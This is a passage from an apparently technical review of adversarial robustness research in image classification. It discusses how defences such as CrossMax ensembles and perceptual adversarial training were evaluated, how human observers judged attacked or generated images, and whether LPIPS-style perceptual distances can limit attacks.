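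This is weak evidence that perturbations within 8/255 change what people see. The two pictures appear to come from CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels and can be ambiguous even when unaltered. Fort gives no count of the answers and no comparison with the unaltered pictures. People choosing from a short list can also agree on a label that a picture only vaguely resembles, as Dujmović and colleagues found with synthetic patterns. Fort had also helped design the attacked model and was arguing that some of its failures should not count against it. The lecture supports the claim that some successful attacks mislead people too, but provides no evidence of how often this happens.

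Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) had proposed the model in *Ensemble everything everywhere* as an alternative to adversarial training. It stacks noisy copies of a picture at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, and classifies them together. It also makes predictions from several intermediate layers of the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may leave earlier layers still responding to a dog. The CrossMax rule combines these predictions so that one overconfident layer cannot determine the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255. They also found that attacks on the model produced recognisable images of the target class, which they took as a sign of robustness.

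A team that included Tramèr soon published an attack that reduced the accuracy to almost zero, but the attack's code had an error. It applied the limit to each round's changes from the previous round's output, instead of to the total change from the original photograph, so the perturbation could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. Fort found the error in December 2024, and the team acknowledged it.

In the corrected version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found the original claims much too high. The defence's random noise and its CrossMax rule mask the gradient, so an attacker who follows it directly misses many perturbations that would work. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked a copy of the model that averaged the predictions, averaged the gradient over many random draws, and transferred the resulting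 images to the real defence. They tested 100 images from each collection and averaged ten runs:

| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transferred from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
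| Best combination of attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of its network. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models because neither the models nor their training code was public, so the two figures are compatible. Fort's figure could still fall if a better attack succeeds on more images. Both figures are less than half of the 48% first claimed, and the dispute is now about how much of the small remaining robustness is real.

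Images with changed labels cannot explain the drop. If 28% of the errors under attack on CIFAR-10 were invalid, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, removing those images would raise the defence's accuracy from 10.9% to only about 14.5%. Zhang and colleagues also printed a sample of their perturbations. Some resembled the target class, including one that turned a cat into a dog, while others showed nothing recognisable. They conclude that a model can produce recognisable perturbations without being robust, and note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, did so too.

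### When a changed answer counts as an error

If an audience agrees with a model that an altered house is a road, the model's new answer is not clearly an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using three different rules to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A rule can compare the model's answer on the altered image with its earlier answer, with the correct label of the original image, or with the correct label of the altered image. The rules agree if the model was right at first and the change leaves the correct label alone. They disagree when the label changes:

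| Case | Compared with the earlier answer | Compared with the original's label | Compared with the altered image's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda, model now says "gibbon", people still say "panda" | Error | Error | Error |
| House, model now says "road", people also say "road" | Error | Error | Correct |
| Digit 3, model still says "3", people now say "5" | Correct | Correct | Error |

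Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third rule because it alone guarantees that the model has misclassified the altered image. It is also the hardest to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, altered images usually have no labels of their own. That paper uses the original's label instead. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, puts both images in the same class. That definition would exclude the house from the test.

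Defenders of the original label can reply that anyone who saw the unaltered photograph would still call it a house. On this view, the alteration fooled people as well as the model, and their agreement does not make the answer correct. Elsayed and colleagues likewise scored people's answers against the original label.

The appropriate rule depends on what the classifier is for. If someone tampers with the feed from a car's camera, the road ahead has not changed, and the car needs the original label. If someone changes a 3 to a 5 on a form, a program that transcribes the form should output "5", even though a fraud investigator would want to know about the 3. A threat model should therefore specify whether an attack succeeds when the classifier mislabels the altered image or when it mislabels the original scene.

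Even for the camera, a perfect score on the original labels may be impossible. If an altered 3 is identical to a 5 that someone could have written, no classifier can label both correctly from the image alone. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. This raised their model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the model still trailed people by about 17 points.

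A fixed list of excluded images would also be hard to justify, because the attack perturbs each image differently for each model. An image made invalid by the attack on one model may still be clear after the attack on another. Keeping the original labels and reporting human accuracy on the same attacked images would be fairer, although it would require new human judgements for every model.

### Large changes that leave the model's answer intact

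*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reverses the usual limit on perturbations by requiring the attack to change the image by at least a set ℓ2 norm while the model keeps its correct answer. At each step, the attack adjusts the image to increase the model's confidence in the original label, then pushes the image back out if it has come too close to the original. The resulting images can look like coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 still gives them the original CIFAR-10 label with nearly 100% confidence.

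The study released an interface for a human experiment but ran only a pilot, with five participants and 260 judgements. Participants chose among the ten classes or pressed "Cannot tell". Some images contained random noise of the same ℓ2 norm in place of the attack.

| ℓ2 norm (0–1 scale) | Grey levels per value, if spread evenly | People correct, attack | "Cannot tell", attack | People correct, noise |
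| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 88% | 0% | 81% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 83% | 5% |

The model classified every attacked image correctly. Each percentage for the attack is based on 12 to 40 judgements, and the 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12. The pilot is still large enough to establish that people fail to recognise the object while the model classifies it correctly, because the gap in accuracy reaches about 90 points. It is too small to show whether the attack hides the object more or less than noise does.

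People mostly see no object in these images, so they are not invariance attacks in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, which would make people see a new object. The certified digit model failed to respond to strokes that people could read, whereas this attack adds patterns that push the network towards the original label. An adversarially trained model with 45% accuracy against ordinary attacks kept its label on every image, as did an undefended one. The study reports almost no correlation between resistance to the two kinds of attack, but the correlation means little because the new attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against every model compared.

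None of the three scoring rules clearly counts the model's answer as an error. The answer matches both the model's earlier answer and the original image's label, and people don't agree on a label for the altered image. The model's confidence is wrong, however. Two common checks that use confidence to detect unusual inputs flagged none of these CIFAR-10 images, not even those for which most participants pressed "Cannot tell".

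## Robust classifiers that disagree with human judgement

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's perturbations made people name a different animal, so robust models must use some of the patterns that people use. Reznik and colleagues warn against inferring from this that people and robust models categorise images alike. They tested this with images designed to make robust classifiers disagree. People mostly agreed with one another about these images, but they agreed with each classifier only about half the time.

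### Images that divide two classifiers

Two accurate classifiers give nearly the same answers on ordinary photographs, even if they rely on different features. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network would agree with people on most photographs without using any of the features people use. To expose such differences, they proposed controversial stimuli, images that two models confidently place in different classes.

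If model A labels an image "3" and model B labels it "7", a person's answer can match at most one of them. Every answer is therefore evidence against at least one model. The experimenter also doesn't have to assume that an original label is still correct. For this pair of digits, a simple score is

c(x) = min { p_A(3 | x), p_B(7 | x) }

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities the two models assign. The score is high only if both models are confident in their different answers.

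Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise a slightly stricter version of this score. When they paired a standard model with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When they paired two robust models, the images were often unrecognisable. Such images can show that a model is overconfident, but they can't show where people would put the boundary between a lion and a race car.

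Reznik and colleagues therefore searched through the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Their four classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of target classes A and B, the search minimised

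L(u) = −log f₁(A | x(u)) − log f₂(B | x(u))

Here u is the generator's input, x(u) is the image it produces, and f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. If both classifiers give their own target a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, the loss is 2.31, so the loss is low only when both classifiers give their targets a high probability.

Of the input's 130 numbers, 128 control the details of the picture and two set the mixture of classes, for example 60% lion and 40% race car. An evolutionary algorithm draws 22 candidate inputs, generates an image from each, computes the losses and moves its next draws towards the better candidates, repeating this for up to 500 rounds. It uses only the classifiers' probabilities, so a defence gains no advantage by masking its gradients.

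The targets came from eight ImageNet classes, including a frog, a golden retriever, a container ship and a military plane. The experimenters combined the 56 ordered pairs of these classes with the six possible pairs of four classifiers. They ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three highest-scoring images, for a total of 1,008.

### How people labelled the images

Sixty people each labelled 168 of the images, so every image had ten answers. Participants chose between the two target labels and marked each choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". They had no time limit and did not know that the labels were the predictions of two classifiers.

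| Predictor of a participant's choice | Images | Agreement (guessing: 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four classifiers | Built to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Built using only the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| Another participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants | Same as in the first row | 85.0–86.8% |

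Ambiguous images do not explain the low agreement in the first row. On images that all ten participants labelled the same way, the four classifiers matched people's choices 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants were certain, the classifiers matched their choices 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched about 93% of the time.

On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive relationship (0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the transformers showed no significant relationship.

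The generator always received a mixture of the two classes, so some of the pictures are hybrids, and participants could not answer "neither". They may have agreed on a label partly because the other was easy to rule out, as Dujmović and colleagues found with synthetic patterns. That would weaken the claim that participants saw a lion, but the classifiers would still have preferred the label participants rejected.

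### What agreement at chance means

The experiment's design partly determines the figures in the first row. Each image has one classifier on each side, so every human answer matches exactly one of the two. Agreement across all four classifiers must therefore average about 50%, whatever people choose, and the four published figures average 50.0%.

The design does not fix in advance whether people side with one classifier more than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation, and that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four classifiers came close to that score with real participants. In the six head-to-head comparisons, people sided with a given classifier 42.1% to 57.9% of the time, and no pair differed significantly from an even split. The experiment therefore shows that none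 of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others, and that all four made confident choices that people rejected.

The experimenters kept these images because two classifiers disagreed about them, so the result measures the worst mismatch the search could find rather than typical agreement. It does not show that robust classifiers recognise lions only at chance level. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the four classifiers choose the correct label from 1,000 options 71.0% to 79.7% of the time. They would presumably do much better if they only had to choose between a lion and a container ship.

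Agreement rose to 64.6–72.0% for classifiers that had played no part in the search. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to the classifiers under attack. The 17 further classifiers give a better idea of what robust models have in common, because the experimenters did not use them to make or select any image. On average, they agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with each other (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

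Even that gap may be larger than the difference on everyday images, because the search targeted pictures that divide robust classifiers. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. Nobody ran a similar search against individual people, which would be very difficult, and Reznik and colleagues accept that one might reveal blind spots in people too.

### How a model can steer people and still disagree with them

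Attacks on a robust model can change what people see even if the model shares only some of their features. Suppose a model classifies images as "lion" or "race car" by adding up ten cues, each between −1 (race car) and 1 (lion), and people use only six of them. An attack towards "lion" raises all ten cues, so people begin to see a lion too. A search for controversial images can instead set the six shared cues to −0.5 and the other four to 1. The ten cues then add up to −3 + 4 = 1, so the model classifies the image as "lion", but the six that people use add up to −3, so people see a race car.

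Adversarial training does not require the two sets of cues to be the same. Reznik and colleagues point out that it gives no direct guidance about images outside the budget around each training photograph, and their generated pictures could fall outside that budget.

The definition of a robust feature does not mention human vision either, so a robust model may use features that people do not. One example is Tramèr and colleagues' count of bright pixels.

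This makes it more plausible that someone could alter a robust feature without people noticing, but Reznik and colleagues' experiment does not demonstrate it. The generated pictures are not altered versions of particular photographs, so there is no change to measure or notice. Participants chose a category and never judged whether an image had been altered.

### Very different images with the same label

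Another way to compare robust networks with people is to measure how much an image can change before the network responds differently. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, studied a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 (0–1 scale, 224 × 224 images). They started with a reference image that strongly activated one of the network's output units, such as the one for "cup". They then used an evolutionary search to look for images as far from the reference as possible that still produced nearly the same response.

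Across 77 output units, the resulting images had a mean ℓ2 distance of 271 from their references, about twice the typical distance between two photographs. The units' responses fell by 34% on average, but most of the images still activated their unit more strongly than 99.9% of natural photographs did. When the researchers reversed the two goals, a mean distance of only 72, about a quarter as large, was enough to suppress the response completely.

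An image can be far from its reference and still show a cup, so Tausani and colleagues also tested whether people recognised the results. This time the references were photographs from 12 categories. Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by random noise, and chose one of the 12 labels. The search had maximised the difference from the photograph in one of three places:

- in the pixels, which mainly changed brightness and contrast
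- in a middle layer of the network, which mainly changed texture and colour
- in a late layer, which tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects

People's accuracy on the robust network's images fell significantly at each step from pixels to the late layer. For a standard network, they recognised the late-layer images best, but they still recognised the robust network's images better overall.

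Other networks were an imperfect substitute for human observers. Six other networks with ℓ2 adversarial training classified 93.6% of the robust network's pixel-based images correctly, 85.7% of the middle-layer images and 88.8% of the late-layer images. They did slightly better on the late-layer images than on the middle-layer ones, while people did worse on the late-layer images.

The brief exposure probably made unusual pictures harder for people to recognise, and longer viewing might reduce the differences. The result may also not apply to Reznik and colleagues' classifiers, which were ℓ∞-trained. When Tausani and colleagues repeated the search on an ℓ∞-trained network, other ℓ∞-trained networks classified its late-layer images at least as well as its pixel-based ones, but no people took part in that test.

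Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole range of images that a network assigns to a category. They call the set of all images to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9 its perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

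d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If one has ten times the variance of the other two, the ratio is 1.4.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which is the highest possible ratio. The results, averaged over classes, were:

| Images | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Confidently labelled by a standard network | about 3,060 |
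| Confidently labelled by the most robust networks | about 250 |
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 |

On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because if the images a network classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog will be close to one of them. Using a simplified model with ellipsoids, they calculate that the expected squared distance from a random image to the "cat" region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

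The photographs stand in for human perception, but no observers took part. People can recognise a cat in a line drawing, a colour negative or a photograph covered in static, so the images that people call "cat" are much more varied than cat photographs. The gap between 250 and 10 therefore reflects both the difference between networks and people and the difference between all recognisable images and ordinary photographs.

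The sampling method also affects the ratio. Pure random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still nearly pure noise and the ratio stays high. The ratio and the distance the search travels are therefore not independent evidence.

Almost all the samples looked like noise to the researchers, including many from robust networks, and this finding does not depend on the ratio. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks. So even a network that resists most attacks within its budget can be over 90% confident in a label for a picture in which people would see no object.

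### Whether more robust models agree more with people

Across Salvatore and colleagues' 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose, but unevenly. A network with 43% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 still had ratios of 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable. The recognisable samples from a network with 71% accuracy came from classes with ratios of 80 to 140.

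Reznik and colleagues found no such trend among their 17 further classifiers. Agreement with people did not correlate significantly with the classifiers' size or with their accuracy, with or without an attack (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With only 17 models, a correlation must be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The classifiers were also all fairly robust, with accuracies of 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255, whereas Salvatore and colleagues' networks started at 0%.

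Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared a much larger group of 118 models. They used 106 tests from Brain-Score, which compares models with recordings from primate visual cortex and with human behaviour, and also includes engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images. Average scores on the brain tests explained up to 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average scores on the human behaviour tests explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest of three attack budgets. The engineering tasks explained up to 27%.

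At the two larger budgets, scores on many of the individual behaviour tests correlated negatively with robustness, so models that matched people better on those tests were often easier to attack. Some of the strongest positive correlations came from tests that set shape against texture, like the one Veerabadran and colleagues gave their networks. A high score on these tests means that the model classified by shape, as people tend to do, although Hoak and colleagues summarise them as tests of texture preference.

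Hoak and colleagues' largest ℓ∞ budget was 1/255, a quarter of the budget used to train Reznik and colleagues' classifiers. They chose small budgets because larger ones would have reduced many of the models to near-zero accuracy, leaving no differences to compare. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about models that withstand the usual benchmark attacks.

The combined evidence suggests that adversarial training brings a model closer to human judgement than standard training does, but that robust models with higher benchmark scores are not reliably closer than those with lower scores. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of robustness, because the models also differ in design, training data and other ways.

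Another approach is to train a classifier to model both what each class looks like and how to tell the classes apart. In Golan and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, these classifiers predicted people's judgements better than any purely discriminative model, including the adversarially trained ones. Reznik and colleagues suggest testing whether the advantage also holds for ImageNet photographs.

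## Limiting attacks by perceptual distance instead of pixel distance

Limiting attacks by pixel distance rules out some changes that people miss and allows some that they notice. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021, first posted in 2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi instead let the attacker change the pixels by any amount, as long as a neural network's internal responses to the altered image stay close to its responses to the original.

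This is compatible with Sen and colleagues' finding that distance in Inception v3's last hidden layer was a poor guide to visibility, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared responses at several depths, including the early layers. Berardino and colleagues had found that early layers predicted human thresholds better than late ones.

### From network responses to a distance

The distance is called LPIPS, for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", and comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). In the paper's main test, people saw a small piece of a photograph with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The ℓ2 norm matched 63.2% of their choices and SSIM matched 63.1%. Distances computed from trained networks did better than both. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, but a program can score higher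 than that. If 80% of people prefer one version, a program that picks it scores 80%, while two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Each layer of the network covers the image with a grid of positions and produces a list of numbers, its activations, at each one. Laidlaw and colleagues rescale every list to an ℓ2 norm of 1, written ĝ, and divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, which is its width w times its height h:

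φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) )

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂

Suppose the list at one position is (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). If an attack changes it to (6, 8), the rescaled list stays the same and the distance is zero. If the attack changes it to (4, 3), the rescaled list becomes (0.8, 0.6), a squared difference of 0.08. The same change at every position of one layer gives a distance of √0.08, or about 0.28, and at a quarter of the positions it gives about 0.14. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the pattern of responses at a position, not in their overall strength. With AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, LPIPS uses five layers of non-negative activations, so the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2.

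The original version also learned a weight for each activation from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out.

### Attacks and training within an LPIPS budget

Ideally, the limit would use the true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people, and permit everything below the threshold of noticing. Nobody can compute that distance, so LPIPS takes its place in what Laidlaw and colleagues call the neural perceptual threat model. The attacker's problem is

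maximise over x̃ L(f(x̃), y) subject to d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

where f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate network.

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) solves this in small steps. If J records how much each entry of φ moves when each pixel value changes, the best small step points along

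(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

Berardino and colleagues used the matrix JᵀJ to find the distortions that change a model's response most and least. Suppose two eigenvectors of JᵀJ, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, raise the loss equally. The attack's step is 100 times as large along the second, which barely changes the distance network's output. If people are sensitive to that direction, the attack can become visible without exceeding its budget.

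The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) instead subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the distance exceeds ε. It starts with a small penalty and multiplies it by ten if the result is still outside the budget. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) puts a faster version of LPA inside the usual two-layer problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

The faster version skips the final projection, so some training images lie outside the budget.

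### What observers noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the distance on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and an attacked version of it for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on seven attacks, each at three budgets. Besides PPGD, LPA and the two pixel-norm attacks, it included JPEG (which perturbs frequency components), StAdv (which moves pixels) and ReColorAdv (which changes colours).

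| Attack | Budgets | Pairs called different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | 2, 4 and 8 grey levels | 7%, 11%, 39% |
| ℓ2 (0–1 scale) | 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8%, 12%, 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% |

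The average LPIPS distance of each attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated strongly with the share of pairs that people called different (r = 0.94). Even distances from an untrained network correlated better with people's judgments than the ℓ2 norm did. The correlation is between averages for whole groups of images, so it does not establish that LPIPS predicts which individual images people will see as changed. Attacks with the same LPIPS budget can also differ in visibility. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as "remaining imperceptible", but people noticed it 27% of the time, more than six times the rate at which they called identical pairs different.

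The study is also relevant to robust features, because the experimenters computed each attack against a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack. Unlike Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's participants, these observers judged whether the picture had changed. Attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4.7 raised the robust classifier's error rate from 24.7% to 59.0%, while observers called only 12% of the pairs different.

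This is probably the best evidence from human observers that an attack on a robust model can go largely unnoticed, even by people who have just seen the original. The evidence is still indirect, because a robust classifier may keep some non-robust features, which the attack may have exploited, and because nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed.

### Accuracy against unfamiliar attacks

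PAT was meant to protect a classifier against attacks its developers had not anticipated. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at the middle budget for each attack. "All five" is the share of images that the classifier classified correctly under every attack in the preceding five columns. A standard model classified 89.1% of the unaltered images correctly, but no more than 2.4% under any attack in the table.

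| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
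| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

PAT used none of the five attacks in training, yet it more than doubled the best previous score against all of them together. Nearly all of its gain over ℓ2 training came from attacks that move or recolour pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that LPIPS assigns similar distances to different attacks that are about equally visible, so one moderate budget covers them all. An ℓ2 budget large enough to cover shifts and recolourings would be too large to train with. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT model withstood all the unfamiliar attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with less than 5% for models trained against attacks limited by a single pixel norm. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for the standard model.

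PAT did not make classifiers secure within its own budget. LPA cut accuracy on ImageNet-100 to at most 2.4% when it measured distance with AlexNet. Accuracy was at least 39.6% when LPA used the PAT classifier itself to measure distance, at a roughly equivalent budget. That attack is harder because it has to change the classifier's answer without changing the classifier's activations much. When a separate network measures the distance, the attacker can look for changes that affect the classifier but not that network.

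Later work disputes how widely the protection extends. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested the published ImageNet-100 models with an ℓ1 attack that limited the sum of all the changes to 1,200. The PAT model and the ℓ2-trained model both had 0% accuracy. The paper also found that perturbations computed within an LPIPS budget spread over the image in a similar way to ℓ2 perturbations, which may explain why PAT and ℓ2 training gave similar results on several attacks.

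The ℓ1 result is less damaging if people can see the attack, but the paper gives no human detection rate for it. On the 0–1 scale, a budget of 1,200 would allow either a change of 2 grey levels in every colour value of a 224 × 224 image or a change from black to white in 400 pixels. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a comparison of defences against several attacks, places PAT among methods that use partial knowledge of the attacker. That description is more modest than protection against every change that people miss.

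### Changes that the limit permits and forbids

Replacing the distance also changes which features count as robust, because Ilyas and colleagues define robustness relative to a set of permitted changes.

Suppose a classifier separates frogs from birds partly by the average amount of green in the picture. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift that average by at most 8 grey levels. An LPIPS budget may allow a larger shift if the distance network responds weakly to an even change of colour, so the feature could be robust within the pixel budget and non-robust within the LPIPS one. The same applies to the exact position of an edge, because moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change values along a sharp edge by up to 255 grey levels, although few people would notice.

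Conversely, LPIPS can forbid faint, fine patterns that the pixel budget permits. An attack on a standard model changes that model's activations a great deal, and different networks share many features, so the attack may also change the activations of the network that LPIPS uses to measure distance. A feature that was non-robust within ℓ∞ 8/255 could then become robust by definition, but the classifier would be no safer, because a real attacker can still make the change.

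Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, showed that a limit on LPIPS distance can exclude changes that are small in pixel distance. They searched for perturbations that moved the network's activations as far as possible within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. On nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images, the LPIPS distance exceeded 0.5, the threshold they treat as visible to people.

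They call a change of 0.05 "nearly imperceptible to humans", but it is almost 13 grey levels, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ attacks limited to 8 levels. Many of these images may therefore have been visibly altered, as LPIPS indicated. The same study's results also undermine the use of 0.5 as a threshold, since people noticed only 9% of PPGD attacks and 27% of LPA attacks with a budget of 0.5.

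### A distance that attackers can fool

LPIPS is a neural network, so it has adversarial examples too. Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to fix this with R-LPIPS, a version retrained on human judgements while an attacker perturbed one of the images being compared. On one group of distortions, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 reduced agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4–70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 73.7–75.2% for R-LPIPS.

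They then attacked PAT classifiers on CIFAR-10, limiting the perturbations by R-LPIPS distance instead of LPIPS distance. The better classifier's accuracy fell from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA and from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD. The limit was 0.5 with both measures, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances to perturbations that are small in pixels, so the same limit probably permits larger changes. They say that people cannot see the perturbations, but they base this on examples printed in the paper.

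In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked the reference image, which affects both comparisons at once, and found that R-LPIPS was much easier to fool than the earlier test suggested. They also built distances from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, after it had been adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows how often several measures chose the same image as people did. The NIGHTS dataset contains synthetic pictures that differ in pose, shape or number of objects, and BAPPS contains distorted patches of photographs.

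| Measure | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked at ℓ∞ 4/255 | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, attacked at ℓ∞ 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim, three networks tuned on NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| CLIP after adversarial training | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. On BAPPS, the attacker could therefore still reverse most of the robust CLIP model's choices.

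Adversarial training also improved agreement on unaltered images, by 3 to 7 points for most networks. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses non-robust features and leaves features closer to what people see. The advantage on NIGHTS nearly disappeared once they tuned both kinds of network on human judgements from that dataset. Choosing the more similar of two clearly different pictures is a different task from noticing a faint change, so a high NIGHTS score is weak evidence that a distance can be used to limit attacks to changes people won't notice.

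Robust distances also have a drawback for that purpose, because training a distance to ignore every change within an ℓ∞ budget brings back the assumption that such changes don't matter to people. A distance that hardly responds to changes within 8/255 is harder to fool, but it will also give a low value to grain that many observers notice.

### Distances near the threshold of noticing

A measure trained on distortions that people can plainly see can still be inaccurate at the point where a change first becomes visible. Berardino and colleagues found this problem in a network trained on ratings of distorted images. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) tested measures including LPIPS and SSIM on affine transformations, such as shifting or rotating an image. It compared the smallest transformation that people can see with the smallest that each measure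 scores as visible. None of the measures reproduced all the human thresholds, or even the order of people's sensitivity to the different transformations. LPIPS is therefore least reliable for some of the changes that a perceptual limit is supposed to handle better than a pixel norm.

Some evidence supports LPIPS near the threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues' same-or-different test included many faint changes, and Hammou and colleagues found that LPIPS was among the measures that predict how a busy background hides a pattern. But an attacker looks for changes where LPIPS mispredicts what people see, so good average performance gives limited protection.

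### Reporting several measures

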